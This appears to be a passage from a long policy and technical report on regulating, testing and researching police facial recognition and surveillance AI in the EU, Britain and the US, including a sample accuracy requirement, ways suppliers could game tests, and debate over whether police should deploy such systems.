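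The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Nobody may act on a remote biometric match until at least two competent, trained people have separately confirmed it.

This two-person check is weaker than it sounds. The Act's explanatory notes, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allow both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. If both see the same suggested match, their checks won't be independent. EU or national law can also exempt police and border guards, whose matches are the most likely to lead to an arrest, on the grounds that the check is disproportionate.

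### The ban on real-time identification

The Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with three exceptions. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists them as searching for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, preventing an imminent threat or terrorist attack, and searching for people suspected of certain serious crimes. Each exception applies only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it.

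Even then, a court or an independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the authority refuses. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, except in terrorism cases, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. A London-style deployment, with more than 17,000 people on its watchlist, would be very hard to fit within these limits.

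The ban doesn't apply to a shop that looks for thieves on its own behalf. In the EU, a system like the one at Sainsbury's would come under the high-risk rules and data protection law. Police may also search recorded footage, but they need approval within 48 hours unless they are identifying a suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the offence. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone may be based on the match alone.

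Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That should deter companies, but a police force has no turnover, and each country decides to what extent it can fine its own public bodies.

### What applies now, and what the EU postponed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the duties on high-risk systems because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to support them were late.

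| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on real-time identification by police, with its exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for bias | 27 July 2026 |
| Accuracy, robustness, human oversight and limits on searching recorded footage | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| The same duties for older systems that public authorities use | 2 August 2030 |

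As of December 2026, the AI Act restricts when European police may use live facial recognition but doesn't yet require the software to be accurate or robust. The permission to use data on ethnicity to test for bias is useful because nobody can compare error rates between ethnic groups without that data. The permission now covers organisations that use a system as well as those that build it, but it doesn't require users to run any tests.

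Older private systems may escape the new duties for much longer. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A supplier with a weak product therefore has a reason to start selling early and avoid major improvements. Public authorities can't rely on this exemption after August 2030.

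### Britain's separate thresholds

No British law sets a threshold or a maximum error rate for live facial recognition. Police in London and South Wales use a threshold of 0.64, while police in Essex use 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. South Wales Police's own rules require a full written rationale for using a lower threshold. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" on accuracy.

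A national limit on error rates would work for any product, and each police force could set whatever score threshold met it. A single national threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because different companies' scores may not be comparable.

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy, finding that the policy placed sufficient legal constraints on the use of the technology, according to Biometric Update. One of the two claimants was Shaun Thompson, whom the system had confused with his brother. The court decided whether the policy limits officers' discretion enough, but did not decide how accurate the software has to be.

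About 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition in some form by July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. In January the government had announced that it would increase the number of facial recognition vans from 10 to 50 and create a public register of police AI, which would record how forces checked each tool's reliability before using it (Computer Weekly, *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*).

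The government now plans to regulate the technology through its Police Reform Bill. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that a new regulator will be able to pause deployments and that forces will have to show independent evidence that their software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. Two independent teams have tested Essex's software, and only one found a significant difference between ethnic groups. Unless the law states how large a gap is acceptable and how many people a test must include, software could pass because a study was too small to detect a gap.

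Twelve rights groups have asked that police use live facial recognition only with independent approval for each deployment and a reason to think the wanted person will be there, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. The UK government intends to use the technology for general immigration enforcement, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. If that makes watchlists longer, it will produce more false alerts at the same threshold.

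In *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many*, Sampson, a former commissioner, asks why facial recognition doesn't go through type approval and technical testing like those police already use in road safety and DNA profiling. Under type approval, an official body tests a model of equipment against published limits before any force may rely on it. Sampson is now a non-executive director of Facewatch, which sells facial recognition to shops, but that doesn't affect the merits of the argument.

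### The Rite Aid order and American state laws

The United States has no general federal law on police use of facial recognition. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that use it unfairly, and its best-known case is the 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had never tested the system's accuracy before using it, had put poor-quality images on the watchlist and had not tracked false matches. One watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts in five days, at over 130 shops in cities from New York to Los Angeles. No one could have visited all those shops in that time, so even a simple check for impossible journeys would have exposed the fault.

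The FTC's order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years and set conditions for any similar biometric system it used. The company would have to test the system before use and every year afterwards, in conditions like those in its shops, check for differences between groups, and switch the system off if it couldn't control the risks. These duties are sensible, but the order sets no maximum error rate. It also binds only one company, which closed its last shops in 2025, and the FTC has no similar power over city police.

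A few states regulate police directly. Washington's 2020 law requires agencies to test facial recognition in operational conditions before using it for important decisions, and requires suppliers to make their software available for independent tests. Virginia's 2022 law goes further by setting a pass mark. Local police may use only algorithms that have achieved a true positive rate of at least 98% on a relevant collection of pictures in NIST's tests, with minimal variation between demographic groups.

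Virginia's 98% rule sets no limit on false positives. A pass mark needs one, because an algorithm can find almost everyone if its threshold is low enough. NIST also tests on stored pictures, so the score doesn't show how well the software works with a particular camera in poor light.

### What the technical standards specify

ISO/IEC 19795, the international standard for testing biometric systems, distinguishes three kinds of test. A technology evaluation runs algorithms on stored data, a scenario evaluation uses volunteers in a simulated setting, and an operational evaluation measures a system in real use. The standard defines the error rates, explains how to report them with their uncertainty, and has a part on differences between demographic groups. It includes the rule of three for tests without errors and the rule of 30 for tests with some. Under the rule of 30, testers need to observe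 at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. Measuring a false positive identification rate (FPIR) near one in 50,000 that precisely would take about 1.5 million passages, far more than are needed to show that the rate is below a limit.

ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, describes three approaches: statistical tests on data, trials in which people judge the system's behaviour, and formal methods, which prove mathematically that the network's answer can't change within a given range of inputs. A second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods. An engineer might use them to prove that a detector still finds a person when every pixel is up to 5% darker. The standard doesn't specify what percentage to use or how many pictures need such a proof.

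NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is broader and voluntary. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (identify the context and the risks), measure, and manage. Under "measure", an organisation should demonstrate performance in conditions similar to those in which the system will be used and record how far the results generalise. The framework doesn't prescribe how much risk is tolerable.

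| Source | What it requires or describes | Who sets the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, testing, human checks | The supplier |
| Rite Aid order | Yearly tests in realistic conditions | The company |
| Virginia law | 98% true positives in a NIST test | The state, but only for finding people |
| ISO/IEC 19795 | How to run and report biometric tests | Whoever commissions the test |
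| ISO/IEC 24029 | How to assess a network's robustness | Whoever commissions the assessment |
| NIST framework | How to organise risk management | The organisation |

No single error rate suits every use, which is a good reason to leave numbers out of general standards. A person whose phone wrongly rejects them loses a few seconds, while a false match by a street camera can lead to an arrest. Someone still has to choose a figure for each use, and a regulator's code of practice or a purchase contract would be the natural place for it.

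### A sample requirement for a station entrance

The sample below is for police who want to use live facial recognition at one station entrance. The figures are illustrative, but a tester could check each one.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Light | 50 to 20,000 lux on faces, roughly from dim indoor lighting to daylight without direct sun |
| Distance | 3 to 8 metres, with faces at least 60 pixels wide |
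| Crowding | Up to 60 people a minute |
| Watchlist | At most 2,000 pictures, all above a stated minimum quality |
| Finding people | True positive identification rate (TPIR) above 80%, with 95% confidence, by day, at dusk and after dark |
| False alerts | FPIR below 1 in 50,000, with 95% confidence, before any human check |
| Groups | The same TPIR for Black, Asian and white men and women separately, and an FPIR below 1 in 10,000 for each, both with 95% confidence |
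| Sensor failure | If the camera is blocked, frozen or outside its light limits, alerts stop and a fault warning appears within ten seconds |
| Retesting | Every year, and after any change to the software, threshold, camera, camera position or maximum watchlist size |

The same software version must pass every test at the same threshold. If one passer-by in 10,000 was on the watchlist, a system that only just met the limits would produce eight correct alerts and two false ones per 100,000 passages, a precision of 80%.

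The rule on sensor failure matters because an officer can't tell a camera that has stopped working from a street with no wanted people. Automatic checks won't catch every fault, so a member of staff on a test watchlist should also walk past the camera every two hours. Two misses in a row would halt the deployment. At a TPIR of 89%, that would happen by chance in about one in 80 pairs of walks, compared with one in four at a TPIR of 50%.

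### Why one in 50,000 takes 150,000 passages

By the rule of three, an error-free test needs 150,000 passages (3 × 50,000). A system exactly at the limit would complete that many without a false alert only about 5% of the time. The test would take nine or ten average London deployments. Suffolk police recorded 82,590 faces in three days in August 2026, and at that rate the test would take about five and a half days.

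However, a test that allows no errors fails many good systems. London's reported FPIR is about one in 270,000, less than a fifth of the limit, but a system with that rate would still have a 43% chance of at least one false alert in 150,000 passages. A longer test that allows a few errors is fairer. The table compares London's system with one that has a rate of one in 57,000, which the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) predicted for Essex's software with a short watchlist.

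| False alerts allowed | Passages needed | Chance of passing at 1 in 270,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 57,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 57% | 7% |
| 1 | 237,000 | 78% | 8% |
| 2 | 315,000 | 89% | 9% |
| 3 | 388,000 | 94% | 9% |

Allowing two errors in 315,000 passages seems reasonable. The right-hand column shows that a system barely better than the limit will usually fail any of these tests, so suppliers would have to aim for an error rate well below one in 50,000.

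Testers also need a way to identify false alerts without stopping anyone. They could fill the watchlist with pictures of 2,000 volunteers who have agreed to stay away from the station, so that any alert would be false. The volunteers' sex, age and ethnicity should match those of people on real watchlists, because false matches are more common between similar people. Running the test at several stations would reduce repeat passages by the same commuters.

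### Testing each group

A test on passers-by can't give results by ethnic group, because nobody records their ethnicity. Even if someone did, the test would need three million passages to include 150,000 by members of a group that made up 5% of the crowd.

Volunteers make this manageable. Suppose 300 people from each of the six groups walk through the entrance once by day, once at dusk and once after dark, in their own coats and hats and without instructions to look up. To show a TPIR above 80% with 95% confidence, the system must recognise at least 252 of the 300 in each group at each time of day, which makes 18 tests. A system with a true TPIR of 89%, which NPL measured on sunny days, would pass all 18 more than nine times in ten. A system with a true TPIR of 50.7%, which Cambridge researchers measured in Chelmsford in February, would almost certainly fail.

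To check for false alerts, testers can replay the video after removing the volunteers' pictures from the watchlist and filling it with 200,000 others, as NPL did with its list of 180,000. A list 100 times as long should produce about 100 times as many false alerts, so the limit of one in 10,000 becomes one in 100. By the rule of three, 300 people without a false alert are enough to show that the system meets that limit.

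Essex's software would probably fail this part at its current threshold. NPL's FPIR for Black women was 0.83% with the long list. That implies about 2.8 false alerts when 300 women are checked against a list of 200,000, and only a 6% chance of none. The 0.83% figure may come from a single volunteer, which is a good reason to test 300 different women instead of sending a few past the camera many times.

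The limit for each group is five times looser than the overall limit, so a system could pass while treating some groups worse than others. Applying a limit of one in 50,000 to every group would close most of that gap, but would require 1,500 volunteers per group, or 9,000 altogether.

### What it would cost

The 1,800 volunteers, more than four times as many as in NPL's study, would be a large part of the expense. At an assumed £150 each for pay and travel, they would cost £270,000. That would be a lot for one force to spend on testing one entrance, but it is about 0.2% of the £115 million the government plans to spend over three years on identifying, testing and expanding police AI.

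A national body could therefore run the full test once for each product, as in type approval. Each force could run a smaller test at its own site, with about 30 volunteers at dusk, to catch a large drop in TPIR. The smaller test couldn't confirm the FPIR, but a log of confirmed false alerts would provide some evidence of it over time.

The requirement would make the system less useful to police, because a threshold high enough to meet the limit on false alerts will miss some wanted people, and the system must stay off when the entrance is too dark or too crowded. Retesting after every software update could also delay fixes for security flaws. A quicker method is to run the new version on stored video from the last full test and repeat the full test only if the results change by more than a set amount. The testers would have to keep that video secret, or a supplier could tune its software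 to it.

### How a supplier or a force could game it

The easiest way to game the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is to change what counts as a passage. If the software records a new face whenever someone turns their head, 150,000 faces might represent only 50,000 people, and the reported FPIR would be a third of the true rate. Testers should count people with a separate sensor at the entrance.

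A supplier could also make the software discard difficult faces before matching them. This reduces false alerts, but the resulting misses aren't counted if the TPIR covers only the faces that the software kept. NPL's badge scans avoided this problem, because a face that the software never detected still counted as a miss.

Another method is to repeat the test until the system passes. A system with a 9% chance of passing each attempt has about a 60% chance of passing at least once in ten. The testing body should register every attempt in advance and publish the failures.

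A police force can make its results look better by counting unconfirmed alerts as correct, as sometimes happens in London's log. Under the sample requirement, the force would record unconfirmed alerts from live use in a separate column and publish two error rates, one counting those alerts as true and the other as false.

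## What research is proposed, and what would better accuracy leave unsolved?

Current research programmes mostly try to make detectors withstand attacks, bad weather and failed sensors, often on small computers near the camera. They have produced working components but little evidence from real use, and none has published a target for how much error rates may differ between groups. Better accuracy would also leave open whether police should use these systems at all, since it makes tracking everyone easier too.

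### Four research programmes

GuardAI, the EU-funded project behind some of the defences against attacks, runs until September 2027 and also covers self-driving vehicles and 5G networks. *Enhancing Resilience, Efficiency, and Trustworthiness of Edge AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Savva, Demirel and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's plan for drones that watch populated areas. The team will place deceptive objects in view, alter the video and jam the radio links. It will then measure how fast the system responds, how many attacks it withstands, and its false positives and false negatives. The plan sets no passing threshold for any of these measures.

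Some GuardAI components already work. GuardAI's picture purifier runs up to 60 times as fast as the standard kind, and its model is over 85% smaller. Adding an infrared camera raised a vehicle detector's mean average precision from 39.9% to 53.3% on clean drone pictures, and from 16.2% to 20.9% on noisy ones. The second camera did not make the detector more robust in relative terms, because with or without it, the detector kept only about 40% of its clean score in noise.

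SINTRA, a €19.6 million project with partners in four countries, aims to detect threats that a single camera can't. Its field lab in the Dutch port of Moerdijk combines cameras, infrared sensors and microphones. Infrared can show the trace of a body leaning against the inside of a container wall, for example, and microphones can pick up voices. *Boosting safety and security with multi-modal sensing and AI-powered data analysis*, from ITEA, the European network that runs the programme, gives the goals as cutting the false alarm rate from 80% to 30% and the share of threats missed from 60% to 20%.

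The main result so far is that extra sensors raised the AUC for simple crimes such as vandalism from 88 to 92, according to ITEA's *SINTRA field lab develops next-generation security solutions in the Port of Moerdijk* (2025). AUC measures only how well a detector ranks footage, so it doesn't show directly whether SINTRA is close to its goals. A standard model helps, in which the scores of normal and abnormal footage follow bell curves of equal width. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $d$ the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

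$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

An AUC of 92% gives a $d$ of about 2.0. To miss only 20% of threats, a detector like that must flag about 13% of normal footage. If the false alarm goal means that at most 30% of alarms may be false, the detector could meet it only if more than a quarter of all footage showed a crime. Real scores won't follow the model exactly, but crime is so much rarer than this that the difference won't matter much.

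SINTRA plans round-the-clock tests against real crime until August 2027. To measure how often the system misses smuggling, the team will need to know about cases it didn't detect, so it will probably have to stage some incidents with actors.

SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026) recommends that future evaluations include accuracy under attack, the loss in performance when a sensor is missing, and errors in stated confidence. These are good measures, but the report gives none of them when it describes improvements to the project's own thermal cameras, colour cameras and radar.

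FAITH, another EU project, is preparing to monitor Italian trains for fights, damage and abandoned bags, and its main concern is public trust. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in the Public Transport Domain*, Leone, Carboni and colleagues plan to process video on board, anonymise people and collect no biometric data. The first phase will use about 100 small computers. The team has chosen risk-assessment tools and designed the on-board equipment, but had no validated results when it described the pilot in 2025.

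Kshirsagar's 2026 article from the IEEE Systems, Man, and Cybernetics Society proposes a research agenda but reports no new experiments. It emphasizes confident errors that nobody notices and people who trust a system too much or too little. Its near-term priority is a shared set of tests, comparable to crash tests for cars. It places continual learning and better detection of unfamiliar inputs within three to five years, and explainable systems later.

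| Programme | Failure it targets | Method | Measure of success | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAI | Attacks and degraded sensors | Compact defences, several sensors | Attacks withstood, response time, errors | Components tested separately |
| SINTRA | Threats one camera can't detect | Many sensors, one analysis system | 30% false alarms, 20% misses | Port field lab, AUC of 92 |
| FAITH | Public distrust, loss of privacy | On-board processing, no biometrics | A trustworthiness assessment, still in development | Hardware design and risk tools |
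| IEEE article | Silent errors, misplaced trust | Explanations, uncertainty, human review | Calibration, robustness and explanation scores | A research agenda |

### Where the programmes agree and what they leave out

SINTRA, FAITH and Kshirsagar propose AI that supports human decisions, while GuardAI calls for human oversight but aims for systems that can operate autonomously. All four call for testing more than average accuracy. They differ on what to build first. SINTRA adds sensors and analyses their data on a server with four graphics processors, while GuardAI tries to fit its defences onto a small device. FAITH limits the data that leaves the train, which also limits what an investigator could check later.

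SINTRA and Kshirsagar also disagree about explanations. SINTRA's *D2.2 Ethical Data Guidelines Report* (Yorulmaz, Kırkan and Karabulut, 2025) includes a metric for the share of alerts that come with an explanation of which inputs mattered. But Kshirsagar warns that an explanation can seem plausible to an expert without reflecting what the model computed. A system could therefore score 100% on SINTRA's metric and still mislead its operators.

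Some of the worst police stops and shop ejections resulted from failures that a more robust detector would not have prevented, and none of the programmes sets a target for these failures. In those cases, a plate stayed on a hot list after police had found the car, a principal overlooked a cancellation, or a manager approached the wrong shopper.

SINTRA, FAITH and Kshirsagar all list fairness as a requirement. Savva and colleagues mention bias, but define trustworthiness as efficiency, robustness and regulatory compliance. None of the four reports error rates by ethnic group.

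### Does hiding people make detection worse?

Privacy measures can remove evidence, but the loss depends heavily on the method and the detector. In *Only What's Necessary*, Aslam, Ray and colleagues (2026) applied several privacy measures to video and trained an anomaly detector on each version. They also trained a second network to infer private traits, such as gender and skin tone, from video treated the same way. A lower score for that network means better privacy. The table shows their results for CUHK Avenue, a collection of campus videos. The private traits were tested on a separate collection.

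| Treatment | Anomaly detection (AUC) | Inference of private traits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 70.2 |
| Every fifth frame only | 77.1 | 69.0 |
| People blurred | 75.6 | 62.4 |
| People masked | 68.4 | 59.1 |
| Background removed | 50.6 | 68.2 |

Removing the background made detection no better than guessing, because the detector relied on the scene. It barely improved privacy, because the people remained visible. Aslam and colleagues recommend blurring people and keeping every fifth frame, which scored 73.9 for detection and 61.4 for private traits. This protection is still weak, because the network that predicts private traits kept nearly 90% of its original score.

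Newer detectors seem to lose much less performance when people are masked. *Unmasking Performance Gaps* (2025), by Abdulaziz and SINTRA co-lead Bondarev, tested four of them on UCF-Crime, a collection of real surveillance videos. Replacing people with solid black shapes reduced the AUC of one detector, UR-DMU, only from 85.9% to 85.1%. One likely reason is that the shapes still move like people, and the detector relies more on unusual movement than on details of appearance.

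However, AUC can barely change even when performance changes substantially at the threshold an operator uses. Blurring people lowered UR-DMU's AUC by just 0.2 points but raised its false alarm rate from 2.4% to 6.1%. On a camera that records nothing unusual, that would mean 88 minutes of false alarms a day instead of 34. Masking people slightly raised the AUC of another detector, BN-WVAD, but also raised its false alarm rate from 48% to 99.65%.

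### When less information helps

Removing part of the picture can help if a model relies on the wrong part. Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025), in *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, found that several kinds of action-recognition model tend to judge what people are doing from the background. Giving a model a separate cut-out of the person reduced this bias by 3.78%, so it is only a small part of the solution.

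Skeleton-only video goes further by replacing each person with a moving stick figure. In *Action Hints*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps detectors in places they weren't trained for. The scores in the table are AUCs, and the detectors in the first two rows were trained on the same campus video collection, ShanghaiTech.

| Detectors | UBnormal | NWPU | UCF-Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
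| Two that use the picture | 58.6–59.5 | 58.3–61.1 | 52.9–53.3 |
| Two that use skeletons | 67.0–68.8 | 56.4–57.6 | 51.6–51.8 |
| The new skeleton detector | 74.5 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| LAVAD, which combines large models | not tested | not tested | 80.3 |

The first two rows make the fairest comparison because they share a training collection. Using skeletons improved results a lot on UBnormal, which consists of computer-generated scenes, but made them slightly worse on the two collections of real video. The new detector did better partly because it had trained on a much wider range of actions. It still trailed LAVAD by almost 18 points on UCF-Crime. It also treats any frame without a person as normal, so it would miss a fire in an empty street.

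A test of privacy measures should therefore use new sites and a fixed threshold. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) recommends this for anomaly detectors in general. *Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds a check for reliance on background. It uses AI to turn stills from crime videos into new videos of ordinary activity in the same places. Any alarm on the new videos is false, and a high alarm rate suggests that the detector has learned to recognise the place.

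Other designs try to avoid the trade-off. *Privacy Beyond Pixels* (2025) removes private information from a model's internal features rather than from the picture, and reports accuracy close to that on untreated video. The camera still has to capture the original picture, so this protects people only if the device doesn't store or send that picture. Radar captures no faces and works in fog and darkness, but it can't read a number plate or match someone to a photograph.

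### What fits beside a camera?

Processing video beside the camera protects privacy because the footage can stay on the device, but it limits how large a model can be. In *From Skeletons to Semantics*, Sethupathy, Dumka and Schagen (2026) ran two systems on the same compact computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. One classified skeletons, and the other used a vision-language model with 35 billion parameters.

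| | Skeletons | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
| Frames processed per second | 41.9 | 1.34 |
| Peak memory | 14.5 GB | 101.7 GB |
| Delay before a result | 2.5 s | 5.5 s |

The skeleton system was about 31 times as fast as the larger model and used a seventh of the memory. But it can't easily distinguish handing over a wallet from shaking hands, and it sometimes treated a shadow as another person. The larger model can use objects and surroundings to tell such cases apart. Sethupathy and colleagues, who work for the consultancy Sopra Steria, measured speed on less than eight minutes of video and didn't test whether the larger model was more accurate.

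One proposal is to use skeletons to decide when to run the larger model. This saves computation, but as in other cascades, anything the first model misses never reaches the larger one.

Defences against attacks also require a lot of computation. GuardAI's lighter purifier takes 3.1 seconds to clean one high-resolution face picture, and a camera recording 25 frames a second would capture about 78 more in that time. The purifier could clean a single picture before an important decision, but it could not keep up with live video.

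Making a model smaller can also weaken its defences. Savva and colleagues cite studies in which adversarial training became much less effective after engineers converted a model's numbers from 32-bit to 8-bit. A buyer should therefore test attacks on the compressed version that will run beside the camera, since the original may be more robust.

Some savings don't require a weaker model. SINTRA uses a detailed laser scanner during development to check its radar, so the finished system needs only the radar, which is cheaper. An EU project described by CORDIS, the EU's research database, cut the extra work of encryption by more than 70% by encrypting only selected parts of each video, but it is still a proof of concept.

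### Do camera systems reduce crime?

Ordinary CCTV seems to reduce some crime. Piza, Welsh and colleagues reviewed 40 years of evaluations in *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (2019) and found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Alexandrie's *Surveillance Cameras and Crime* (2017), which covered only randomised and natural experiments, also found falls, of 24% to 28% in streets and urban subway stations, but none in car parks.

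These studies mostly concern cameras without facial recognition, so they don't show what facial recognition adds. Johnson and colleagues studied 268 American cities in *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities* (2024). They linked police use of facial recognition to lower rates of serious violence and homicide, but not to wider racial gaps in arrests for violence. This is the best evidence for the technology, but cities that adopt it may change their policing in other ways at the same time. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked facial recognition to larger racial disparities in arrests. American police mainly use facial recognition to search stored images, so neither study is much evidence about live recognition.

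There doesn't seem to be a published controlled trial of whether live facial recognition reduces crime. The 1,500 arrests it led to in London in 2026 show that it finds wanted people, but officers might have caught some of them anyway, and the number of arrests doesn't measure how many offences were prevented.

A trial would be feasible. Suppose a town centre has 200 recorded crimes a month and the cameras reduce them by 5%. If only random variation mattered, about 31 town-months with the cameras and 31 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. Ten towns could provide that in a little over six months by using the cameras in randomly chosen months. Real crime varies more than this, so the trial would need to run longer, and researchers would also have to check whether crime moved to neighbouring streets.

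### If the systems worked, should police use them?

The best argument for using these systems is that police have to look for wanted people, and an accurate system does this with few mistakes. London's police scanned about 3,100 faces for each arrest in 2026 and recorded only 17 false alerts. Officers working from memory also stop the wrong people, and those errors rarely appear in a public log. UNICRI, the United Nations institute for crime and justice research, says responsible AI can help police protect communities, but also warns of significant risks to human rights and of more surveillance. Supporters can also cite the High Court's finding that the Metropolitan Police's policy puts sufficient legal limits on the technology.

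Critics reply that the comparison leaves out everyone who wasn't stopped. An officer with a photograph can't check millions of passers-by or reconstruct where each of them went. Hartzog and Selinger argued for a complete ban in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression* (2018) because they expected procedural rules to fail as the technology spreads.

Better accuracy makes this objection stronger because errors currently limit what police can do. If software made false matches a thousand times less often, police could use a watchlist of ten million pictures, covering a large part of the population, and wrongly flag no more passers-by than with the list of 10,000 in the earlier example.

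The same applies to tracking. If each link between cameras were 99.9% reliable instead of 95%, the system would get a whole route across ten cameras right 99% of the time instead of 63%. A network that had made too many mistakes to follow everyone could then reliably record who attended a protest or visited a clinic.

There is evidence that governments can use facial recognition to control dissent. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues found that local governments in China bought more of the technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. China lacks the independent courts and free press that might restrain British or American police, so we can't assume the same would happen in Britain or the United States. But the study shows that facial recognition can work well for a purpose many people would reject.

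Supporters answer that the law should limit these uses, and that keeping software inaccurate would be a poor safeguard because its mistakes would harm innocent people. This is a good argument for fixing the errors, but a less convincing one for deployment, because the limits can change after the cameras are in place. Britain already plans to use live recognition for immigration enforcement, and London's police have used it at a protest.

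Some proposals fall between a ban and general use. Some rights groups want each deployment to require independent approval and a reason to expect the wanted person there. Police could still search for a dangerous fugitive at a particular station, but they couldn't scan a shopping street for 17,000 people at once. They would miss some arrests under such a rule, and more accurate software wouldn't settle whether the rule is worth that loss.
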